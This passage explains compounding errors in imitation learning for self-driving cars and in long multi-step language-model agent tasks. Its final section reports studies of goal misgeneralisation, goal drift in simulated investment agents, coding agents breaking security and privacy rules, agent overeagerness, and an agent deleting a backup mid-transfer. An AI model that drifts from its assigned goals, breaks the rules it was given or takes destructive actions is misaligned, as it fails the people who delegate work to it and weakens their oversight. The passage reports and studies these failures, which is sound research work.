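DAgger is awkward to use on a real road because the early policies make their mistakes among other cars, and the expert has to supply steering angles without feeling the car respond. Developers of driving systems have more often artificially created the situations missing from the expert's demonstrations.

For each camera image, Pomerleau's software generated 14 more, which showed the road as it would look from positions up to 1.75 metres to the left or right. It adjusted the steering label of each to bring the vehicle back. On a long straight stretch, a network that trains as the person drives gets hundreds of nearly identical images and loses its ability to take a curve. The generated images helped prevent this. Pomerleau also kept a varied stock of 200 images and replaced 15 at a time, mostly those on which the network already did best.

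The network trained for about five minutes while a person drove the van at 4 miles per hour. It could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not been trained on. It drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or it came to a difficult intersection.

A quarter of a century later, NVIDIA used the same method on a larger scale. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a network with about 250,000 parameters that turned the image from one camera into a steering command. They wrote that without extra training images the car would "slowly drift off the road". Two additional cameras recorded off-centre views, and software generated further shifts and rotations, typically about twice as large as those of human drivers. Each altered view was labelled with the steering that would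 return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds. The software treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees.

Bojarski and colleagues designed the two-second rule for how the car should recover, although they did not hand-code the detection of lane markings.

The training data came from about 72 hours of driving. On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to nearby Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns between roads. It also drove ten miles on a multi-lane highway without an intervention. This was considerable progress from DAVE, the earlier project that inspired it, whose small radio-controlled car crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. But if each takeover on the road lasted six seconds, the time Bojarski and colleagues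 counted for an intervention in their simulator, 98% would still mean one takeover every five minutes.

Synthetic views help only with the mistakes they simulate. Shifting an image sideways teaches a network to return to its lane, but not how to recover after braking too late or misjudging a gap in traffic. Waymo's ChauffeurNet went further. Iberraken and Adouane (2023), in *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, report that its developers considered standard imitation insufficient for complex scenarios. They perturbed the recorded driving to create situations such as collisions, and the resulting model could drive a real vehicle.

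Reinforcement learning deals with covariate shift more directly because the policy trains in the situations its own actions create. However, it needs a setting where the policy can make mistakes safely, and Iberraken and Adouane note that developers usually both trained and tested such driving systems in simulation. A policy trained in simulation faces another mismatch on the road because real images differ from simulated ones.

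### What recordings don't show

Recordings show what an expert did, but seldom why. For example, a network may receive the car's current speed along with the camera image. In recordings of city traffic, a car that is stopped is nearly always still stopped a tenth of a second later. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" therefore predicts the driver's behaviour very well, but a car that follows it will stay at its first red light even after the light turns green.

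This is *causal confusion*, in which the imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. De Haan and colleagues named the problem in 2019, and Codevilla and colleagues described the stranded car the same year in a study of the limits of behaviour cloning.

The example also shows that a rule with a tiny *e* can fail completely. Suppose a ten-minute recording at ten images a second contains one stop, and the rule is wrong only when the driver sets off again. That is one error in 6,000 images, but the car stands still for the rest of the drive, which is the kind of outcome the quadratic bound allows. More recordings of the same sort would not help much, because the rule would fit them equally well. DAgger could help, because the expert would label each image of a stationary car at a green light with "accelerate".

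Recordings may also leave out where the driver meant to go. If two drivers reach the same intersection and one turns left while the other goes straight, the images are the same, so a network trained on images alone cannot determine which action the passenger wants. Iberraken and Adouane describe a proposal to add a high-level command, such as an instruction to turn, to both the training data and the network's input. Without such a command, the choice of route becomes another sub-decision left to the network.

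### When longer tasks carry no penalty

The quadratic bound describes the worst case for a given *e*, and later theorists asked how often that case arises. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarises a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that the length of the task may not hurt plain imitation at all if the model is trained with log-loss. This objective, commonly used to train language models, penalises the model more the less probability it gave to the expert's action.

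Foster and colleagues compare whole runs, whereas the older analysis compared single steps. If the learner's and expert's runs are distributed so similarly that 99% of them can be matched, the learner loses at most 1% of the achievable total reward, however long the run is. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with task length once rewards were scaled to the same total.

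This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound, because that bound holds *e* fixed while *T* grows. Demonstrations that are twice as long contain twice as many labelled steps, and if one policy serves for all the steps, the additional data may halve *e*. Doubling *T* then doubles *eT*² instead of quadrupling it. The largest possible total cost also doubles, so *eT*² remains the same share of it. The argument fails if each step requires a different skill, because longer demonstrations then provide no extra practice at any one skill.

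Foster and colleagues' result also requires that the learner can match the expert's behaviour exactly most of the time. That is reasonable when the choice is whether to press a button. But a steering angle can take any value in a range, and a learner that chooses 4.01 degrees when the expert chose 4 has not matched the expert exactly.

### Continuous actions

Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example of the difficulty. A learner given *n* exact samples of a smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1 can get within about 1/*n* of the function everywhere, but the probability that its answer is *exactly* right can be zero for any *n*. When it is zero, *e* in the quadratic bound is 1, and the bound allows the learner to fail at every step. Rounding angles to a grid makes exact matches possible but leaves a rounding error at each step, and the result depends on how the system responds to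 that error.

It can respond very badly. Consider a one-dimensional system whose deviation *x* from its target changes by the rule

*x*ₜ₊₁ = ±1.1 *x*ₜ + *u*ₜ,

where *u* is the control and the learner does not know whether the sign is plus or minus. If the sign is plus, *u* = −1.1*x* cancels the deviation in one step. If it is minus, the same control multiplies the deviation by −2.2. Whatever fixed multiple of *x* the learner chooses as its control, the deviation grows by at least 10% a step for one of the two signs. The expert's demonstrations don't reveal the sign either, because the expert has no deviation to correct.

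This toy system is unstable, meaning that deviations grow if nobody intervenes. The main theorem is more surprising because it covers stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of stable systems that look identical in the expert's demonstrations. Doing nothing would be safe in both. But in one of them, copying the expert in the directions that the demonstrations cover cancels an interaction that had kept the system stable, so small errors in the remaining direction grow. For the worst system in the family, the error in operation is at least proportional to 1.05^*T* times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^*T* is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

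The theorem applies to every method that learns only from recorded demonstrations, if the resulting policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and has no randomness beyond a fixed amount of noise. In a simulation of the constructed system, the cloned policy's error in operation rose during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random controls did better than any learned policy.

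These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues designed their system to be hard. The walking robot also had continuous actions, but its shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. The theorem shows that low error on demonstrations cannot guarantee good behaviour in operation, even in a system that looks harmless. Experiments would have to determine how often real robots resemble the constructed system.

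Policies outside the theorem's conditions can do better. One option is *action chunking*, in which the policy selects several actions at a time and carries them out without using new observations. In a stable system, errors fade during each chunk because the policy is not reacting to them. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by refining random noise, helped in the simulation, and chunks of four or eight actions helped further. However, the robot cannot respond to anything new until the chunk ends.

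The other remedy is better data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the usual path and the expert corrects deviations. This gives some theoretical support for Pomerleau's and NVIDIA's use of shifted images. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both chunking and wider data, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent exponential growth.

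Simchowitz and colleagues show that in an unstable system, the errors of any policy learned from demonstrations alone will, in the worst case, at least double with each step until they reach a ceiling. The learner then needs another source of information, such as practice in the system or an expert it can question, as in DAgger.

### How much data a guarantee needs

A developer also has to find out whether a trained system is good enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argue that this is far harder for end-to-end systems. (Both worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology.)

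Checking a failure rate of *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε* examples. If a car may fail in at most one situation in a billion, for example, a car that fails twice that often will fail on average once in 500 million situations, so a test much shorter than that cannot distinguish it from one that meets the limit. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to take several orders of magnitude more examples than checking.

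A modular system may avoid this if an accident requires several things to go wrong together. For instance, a car might hit another vehicle only if the camera and radar both miss it and it is in a dangerous position. If each of these three events has a probability of about one in a million and they are nearly independent, the probability of all three is about 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to measure directly. But by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, around 16 million examples in which none of the three occurred would be enough to bound each probability at one in a million with 95% confidence. Multiplying the three bounds gives a bound of about 10⁻¹⁸ for the accident, which is why they call the saving in data exponential.

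The result depends on the assumption of near-independence, which allows each event to be slightly more likely when the others have happened, by a factor *c* of 1.1 in the paper's example. If heavy snow blinds both sensors, *c* might be closer to 500,000, so that the radar misses half the vehicles that the camera misses. The chance that both miss a vehicle is then one in two million, where independence would give one in a trillion. Measuring *c* requires examples in which the camera has already failed, and these are about as rare as the failures the method was supposed to spare developers from observing.

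Their calculation also includes a term for accidents that happen even though every module works. They assume this term is close to zero and give the example of a tyre that suddenly explodes, but it also has to cover every hazard for which nobody built a module. The 2016 argument about side effects started from the incompleteness of such lists of hazards. The saving comes from having several safeguards that rarely fail together. The failure probabilities of two end-to-end networks that use different sensors and can each stop the car would multiply in the same way if their failures were independent.

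The more recent *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) finds a smaller advantage from training on intermediate steps, in a different setting. It studies models that produce an answer by applying one learned rule *T* times in a row. If the training data include every intermediate step, the number of examples needed does not depend on *T*, for any class of rules that is learnable in the standard sense. If the data include only the final answer, the number grows at most linearly with *T*. That increase can still be substantial for long chains, but it is far slower than exponential growth.

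Intermediate targets can make learning harder. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of rules in which learning a single step takes many examples, but learning the result after two steps takes none because that result is always the same. Driving has a mild version of this problem. Iberraken and Adouane observe that a modular driving system analyzes the whole scene, even though usually only a few of the detected objects matter for the next decision.

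As a compromise between end-to-end learning and a modular design, Chen and colleagues trained a network to estimate just 13 quantities from the camera image, such as the car's angle to the road and its distance from the lane markings. An ordinary controller then computed the driving commands from these estimates. The system drove several tracks in a racing simulator, and an engineer could have compared each estimate with its true value.

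## Experiments on language models carrying out long sequences of steps

A language model's earlier answers stay in its input, so its mistakes can lead to more mistakes, much as steering errors do. Language models are easier to experiment on than cars because researchers can add mistakes to the record of a conversation, or remove them, and measure how the next answer changes.

### The running-sum task

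Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model can carry out a long plan when it is given both the plan and the knowledge it needs. They gave the model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and replied with the new total, without writing out its working.

All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken about 69 turns, so its average accuracy must have been closer to 95%.

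Models looked up words and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly when each was the whole task. They made errors when they also had to keep a running total. Larger models performed the task correctly for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones could already do a single step.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that earlier errors did not count again. This per-step success rate fell as the runs went on, so *p*^*n*, with *p* taken from the first step, overestimated the chance of getting all *n* steps right.

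*Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) shows how much the choice of score can matter. In one 64-step run on another summing task, the model gave 45 wrong answers. In 19 of them, it had failed to supply a value it needed from an earlier step. The other 26 were wrong only because of an earlier error, and none contained an independent calculation mistake.

### Planted mistakes

As a run goes on, the input gets longer and contains more of the model's mistakes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

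When the history was entirely correct, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start because the input was longer, while the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect. But accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in these large models. The number of turns was the same, so the errors themselves must have caused the fall. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its input, so a model that sees many wrong totals is likely to produce another.

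Unlike the cloned driver, which lacks examples of what to do near the kerb, the self-conditioned model does the sum correctly when the history contains no errors.

The effect also occurs outside toy arithmetic. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. They report performance drops of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding for a group of models that included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Increasing the number of repeated mistakes from one to five lowered performance by at least another 14%. The coding test used 50 problems that the model had failed on its first try, so the drop may be smaller on easier problems. Training on conversations with planted errors, an approach similar to Pomerleau's use of shifted camera images, reduced the effect.

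Repetition also seems to make recovery less likely. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), 18 models answered questions about videos as clues arrived over several turns. A model that had given a wrong answer once abandoned it on the next turn 61.5% of the time. This rate fell to 44.4% after two wrong turns in a row, 32.9% after three, and 23.5% after four or more. The three-state model's constant recovery rate, *r*, does not fit this pattern. According to the paper, part of the decline comes from selection, because hard questions produce longer runs of wrong answers.

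### Different risks within one run

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored several parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write how many records it had seen, add two numbers, and report whether the record's code had appeared before.

Across 20 runs, totalling 8,000 steps, the count was never wrong. The error rate for local processing, which included the sum, stayed at roughly 0.4% per step, while the hazard rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

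The harder cases came later in the run, which explains the rise. A code can only reappear after 300 steps if the run has lasted that long. For codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model did not miss more repeats in the second half. However, it mistook 39 new codes for old ones after step 200, compared with one before.

Serval then added ten to the count once, in the model's own earlier reply. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, every later step would be marked correct, because adding one to a wrong count is a valid update, even though the final count is wrong. When an exact reminder of the true count preceded each message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

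### Reasoning before answering

Some models write out long private reasoning before each answer, and reinforcement learning has strengthened this behavior. When Sinha and colleagues turned on this reasoning in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers in the history were all right or all wrong.

They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models more towards giving a correct answer and less towards continuing the text. The set-up also deleted the working from earlier turns, and the new working did not refer to earlier answers. In this task, a model can ignore its earlier answers and add the numbers up again, because every word it has received is still in the conversation. An agent that has already sent an email cannot ignore that step and start again.

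The Gemma models still self-conditioned when Sinha and colleagues prompted them to think step by step. Telling models to recheck the previous total at each turn helped Gemma early on, but the rechecking filled its context window and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words in one message, allowed one reply, and looked for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words. With written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the *p*^*n* model, GPT-5's score implies about one error in 10,000 steps. These results are from 2025 and are weak evidence of how far current models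 would get.

A sum is also an easier chain because the numbers can be added in any order. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with matrix multiplication, where order matters. Models failed to multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but again managed far more with it.

### Collapse within sixteen steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reports much gloomier results from 10,664 runs of nine models. Three of the four kinds of task supply a series of operations, such as changes to account balances or edits to a string. In the fourth, an agent has to follow a hidden chain for a set number of hops. Each hop takes a tool call, and only that call reveals where the next one leads. The success rates on this fourth task were:

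| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
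| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Mittal describes this as a collapse from near-perfect success to near zero and concludes that success follows a geometric law, *p*^*n*. The geometric curve fitted best of three candidates in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

The figures in the table do not closely fit a constant per-step accuracy. Each is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per cell, so a single run would move a result by about seven points. Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 hops than at four. The strongest models fell too abruptly for a constant rate. Qwen2.5-72B scored 87% at eight hops, which would imply about 76% at 16, but it scored 13%. Mittal's own pooled data also contradict a constant rate, with per-step accuracy falling from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third.

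Mittal's projections to longer tasks are even harder to use. The paper reports an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Averaging the separate curves of good and bad models might produce a figure like 42%, in which case the projection would not come from a single per-step rate.

Mittal's figure of sixteen hops is far below GPT-5's 2,176 additions, but the two tests have little in common. Mittal's models were mostly small or old, and none ran as a reasoning model. GPT-5 received its whole task in one message and could reason at length before giving one answer, whereas Mittal's agents had to find each hop with a correctly formed tool call. In 21% of Mittal's runs, at least one output was too malformed for the software to read as an action. Mittal's results are better compared with Sinha and colleagues' turn-by-turn test without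 reasoning, and there the two papers roughly agree, since the best model in that test also fell below 50% within 15 turns.

The two studies found opposite effects from shortening the input. Sinha and colleagues found that a model lasted longer when it saw only its most recent turns, while Mittal found that shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks grew longer. The results probably differ because the cuts removed different kinds of information. Sinha and colleagues' task was a running sum, which needs only the word list, the new word and the last total, so dropping old turns removed old mistakes and little that the model needed. Mittal suggests that the agents lost earlier reasoning they still needed.

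*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits this explanation. The accuracy of three models fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20 when the input contained the full dialogue, but stayed high when it contained a verified summary of the current state. Serval's reminders were also exact. A short input seems to help when it is correct and complete, but in ordinary work a person or a system has to ensure that it is.

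### Lengthened agent tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks that look more like ordinary agent work. Their agents used websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated robot. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so unnecessary actions by the agent do not count towards the length. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions.

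One study lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as permission checks before a change to a file, or by joining several independent tasks into one. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, success fell with length in all four domains, but the length at which agents failed varied widely. A robot agent could be reliable at moving one block and fail completely at three moves in sequence, while web agents could cope with a similar number of steps.

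A language model then sorted the failures into seven overlapping types. As tasks grew longer, planning and memory failures came to dominate. In one example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer had finished. To check the sorting, people labelled 40 runs. They agreed with each other at 0.61 and with the model at 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is encouraging, though 40 runs is a small sample for seven overlapping types in four domains.

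Lengthening a realistic task also changes the kind of task it is. An agent stacking two sets of blocks must avoid knocking over the first while building the second, a problem that neither task has alone. In the running sum, by contrast, step 50 is the same operation as step 1. Wang, Bai and colleagues use more realistic tasks, but they cannot separate the number of steps from the difficulty of each step as cleanly.

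### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later turns add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and the last turn adds that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last turn will give three hours instead of the correct five.

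Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instruction was split into pieces and sent over several messages instead of given complete. When the same pieces were sent together in one message, models performed 95.1% as well as with the complete instruction, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared a model's good runs with its bad ones. The score at the 90th percentile fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. Even with the models' randomness set to its minimum, the gap was about 30 points.

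GPT-4o scored 93% when it received the complete instruction at once and 59% when the instruction was split across turns. Two turns were enough to lower the models' scores, so the drop is not mainly an effect of length. The models filled gaps in the request with assumptions, answered too early and then held on to those answers. When a final message repeated every piece of the instruction, GPT-4o's score recovered only to 77%. It had all the information by then, so the earlier conversation was still lowering its score.

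Reasoning did not help here. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, both reasoning models, got worse by about as much as the other models. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. In the running sum, the model has all the information it needs and reasoning helps it use that information, but reasoning cannot supply a missing fact, such as that Jay's snowballs melt. The model could ask for the missing information or wait for it, but it often got these sub-decisions wrong.

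In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) presented 17 models with the possible answers to clinical questions over several turns. This reduced both the models' accuracy and how often they withheld an answer when the suggestions were wrong, by an average of up to 30%. Models that had at first declined to answer switched to a wrong suggestion about as readily as to a right one.

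### Documents after repeated edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studied how damage accumulates in documents that a model edits. The researchers took real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation, and asked a model to make a change and then undo it. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back together in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers could measure damage without writing a correct answer for every edit.

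After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the average score across 19 models had fallen by about half. The best three lost about a quarter: Gemini 3.1 Pro ended at 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.1% and GPT-5.4 at 71.5%. The exception was Python code, which 17 models preserved almost perfectly. Models also improved quickly. The version of GPT-4o tested was 16 months older than the version of GPT-5.4 and ended at 14.7%.

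Errors persisted between edits because they had become part of the file. Self-conditioning through a conversation cannot explain this damage, because each edit took place in a fresh session where the model received the damaged document but none of its earlier replies.

Individual runs declined unevenly, although the average decline looks smooth. Many round trips did almost no harm, while a few lowered the score by 10 to 30 points or more. Losses of at least ten points in one round trip accounted for about 80% of the total damage. A person who checked an early edit and found it perfect would therefore have learned little about the next ones.

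For GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had one of these large losses in the first round trip. Among runs that had avoided them for seven round trips, the counts imply a lower risk of about 5% per further round trip. The model did not necessarily become more careful, since the figures pool easy and hard documents, and the runs without early losses may have been mostly on easier ones. Most documents also had fewer than ten possible edits, so later round trips repeated earlier ones.

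Short tests poorly predicted performance on longer ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits, but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20.

In the main test, the models had to write out the changed files themselves, which gave them many chances to alter something by accident. Laban, Schnabel and Neville therefore gave four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code. With these tools, the models' final scores were six points lower on average, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models often wrote whole files by hand even when they could have run code, and the tools at least doubled the amount of text they had to read. The harness was basic, and a better one might well change the result. No person looked at the document between edits, and someone who opened the ledger might have noticed a missing month.

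### Tools, feedback and more time

Good tools can help a language model complete very long chains of steps without error. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint, using 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next, and a single wrong digit would make the result wrong.

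On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint produced the correct one. If errors were independent, that would mean a per-step success rate of about 99.75%. The share of successful runs falls to 20% when another 71 runs are included, which looped, stopped early or were aborted development runs. On a second provider's servers, only two runs of the same model finished, both with the wrong answer.

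Success depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its input. Without it, runs collapsed, and moving the same text into the model's visible replies did not help. By contrast, the reasoning models in the running-sum test did well without their earlier working, which makes it hard to state a general rule about clearing a model's history. Some of the remaining failures were not random. Several runs jumped from round 39 straight to round 48, and *p*^*n* does not describe a mistake that recurs at the same place.

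*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tended to repeat a tool call that had just failed, because having the failed call in their input made them more likely to try it again. Three attempts within one run are therefore less likely to produce a success than three independent attempts.

Larger trials with tools have had mixed results. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. On tasks about four times as long as the short ones, Qwen3 30B succeeded 22% of the time, below the 33% expected from its results on the short tasks. But three models succeeded at least 79% of the time on the longest tasks.

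Allowing more steps can also help. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of agents on long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 44.5% of the time with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. The extra steps gave the agent time to finish, although on one trip-planning task it spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and reached the limit without writing the plan. In the running-sum task, by contrast, each additional turn brings another number to add and another chance to fail.

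## Experiments on behaviour that departs from the designer's intent

Every step in the running-sum task has one right answer. Most delegated work is less strictly defined, and an agent can carry out each step competently and still produce something its designers did not want.

One reason a system's behaviour can depart from the designer's intent is that training determines behaviour only in the kinds of situation it covers. If two goals call for the same actions in every training example, the reward cannot favour one over the other. The designers discover which goal the system learned only when the two call for different actions. A richer environment contains more features that happen to accompany success, so more goals fit the same training.

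Many tasks produce a useful result only at the end, so the system also has to set its own intermediate goals to measure progress, such as a working login or a passing test. It may keep pursuing one of these goals after the goal has stopped being useful, and longer tasks have more stages where this can happen.

Unwritten limits are missing from the objective altogether, like the vase in the 2016 argument. An agent confined to one folder can break few of them, but an agent with an administrator's login can break a great many. (Among the 3,607 unverified user complaints about agents in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the largest category is "overeagerness", at 43.4%.)

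Less frequent checking makes these problems worse. A person who reviews every action can catch a wrong one before the agent takes another. If the person reviews only after every hundred actions, the agent will on average have taken about fifty more that build on the wrong one, and some of those may be irreversible.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstration of an agent that kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

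The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The designers had specified the reward correctly. Going right had earned as much reward in training as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to optimise something other than the intended reward. Their formal test is whether the agent's run is more probable under a mixture of policies that each optimise some reward than under a mixture of unoptimised ones. An agent that blunders into an enemy would not pass, so its failure would count as a lack of skill. The training data for the stranded car that had learned "if stopped, stay stopped" was ambiguous in the same way.

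A second game shows that an agent can learn to pursue an intermediate goal even when doing so earns nothing. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

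According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation occurs only if training is varied enough to teach an agent robust skills and a proxy accompanies the real goal in training but not afterwards. Nearly every practical problem meets both conditions, but they do not guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then reach coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the right goal by continuing to train on the new levels without reward information from them.

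In a maze game, the agent needed more variation in training. The target's position varied within one corner, and the agent kept using location as its guide until that region was quite large. Varying a misleading feature also requires knowing what it is. The researchers knew because they had planted it in all these games, but a designer may not have thought of it.

### Goal drift over long runs

Language-model agents receive their goals in words, so they do not have to guess them from a reward. But they can move away from a stated goal during a run. This is called *goal drift*. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Each step was one quarter of trading, and the stocks that served one goal worked against the other.

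The drift score is the fall in *φ*, the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal, from a run without pressure to the test run. If *φ* rises, the score is zero. An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

In one test, agents received news articles and stakeholder emails over 30 steps that favoured the other goal but never directly ordered a change. Agents with the profit goal ended with drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93, and those with the emissions goal with 0.25 to 0.37. Adding an instruction to pursue only the assigned goal nearly eliminated the drift, so some of it may have been a reasonable reading of an incomplete brief. A human manager told only to "maximise profits" might also respond if the fund's own stakeholders asked for lower emissions.

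In a harder test, the agent was told to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not buy the wrong stocks in any of 240 runs, even after 64 steps, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell the ones it already held. Across models, agents drifted more through inaction than through action.

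To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift mostly stayed low, so distance from the instructions explains little of it. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random strings, drift rose with the number of replaced messages. They conclude that agents increasingly copy patterns in their own past behaviour, which resembles self-conditioning. They acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and an agent that copies random strings buys nothing, so it gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal.

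In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that newer models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B showed essentially no drift from the assigned goal over 30 steps under pressure. They then had these models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning mostly continued the drift. Reasoning models did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

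After the longest version of the goal-switching test, GPT-5.1 was the only model that reliably returned to zero drift. Many of the others identified the right goal and invested new money in stocks that served it, but they kept the holdings they had inherited, which still served the other goal.

These results come from ten random seeds per condition, and in the pressure test every model inherited the same GPT-4o mini run. The effect also varied widely when Menon and colleagues moved to a simulated emergency room. The results still show that an agent that keeps to its goal when it starts with a clean history can lose that goal when it takes over another agent's work.

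Agents may also be more likely to drift in some directions than in others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents rules that conflicted with values such as security or privacy. Across three models, the agents broke these rules more readily than rules that supported those values. Violations tended to become more frequent as a run went on, particularly when comments in the code included arguments for breaking the rules. Checking compliance only at the start of a run would miss this increase.

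### Rules lost in summaries

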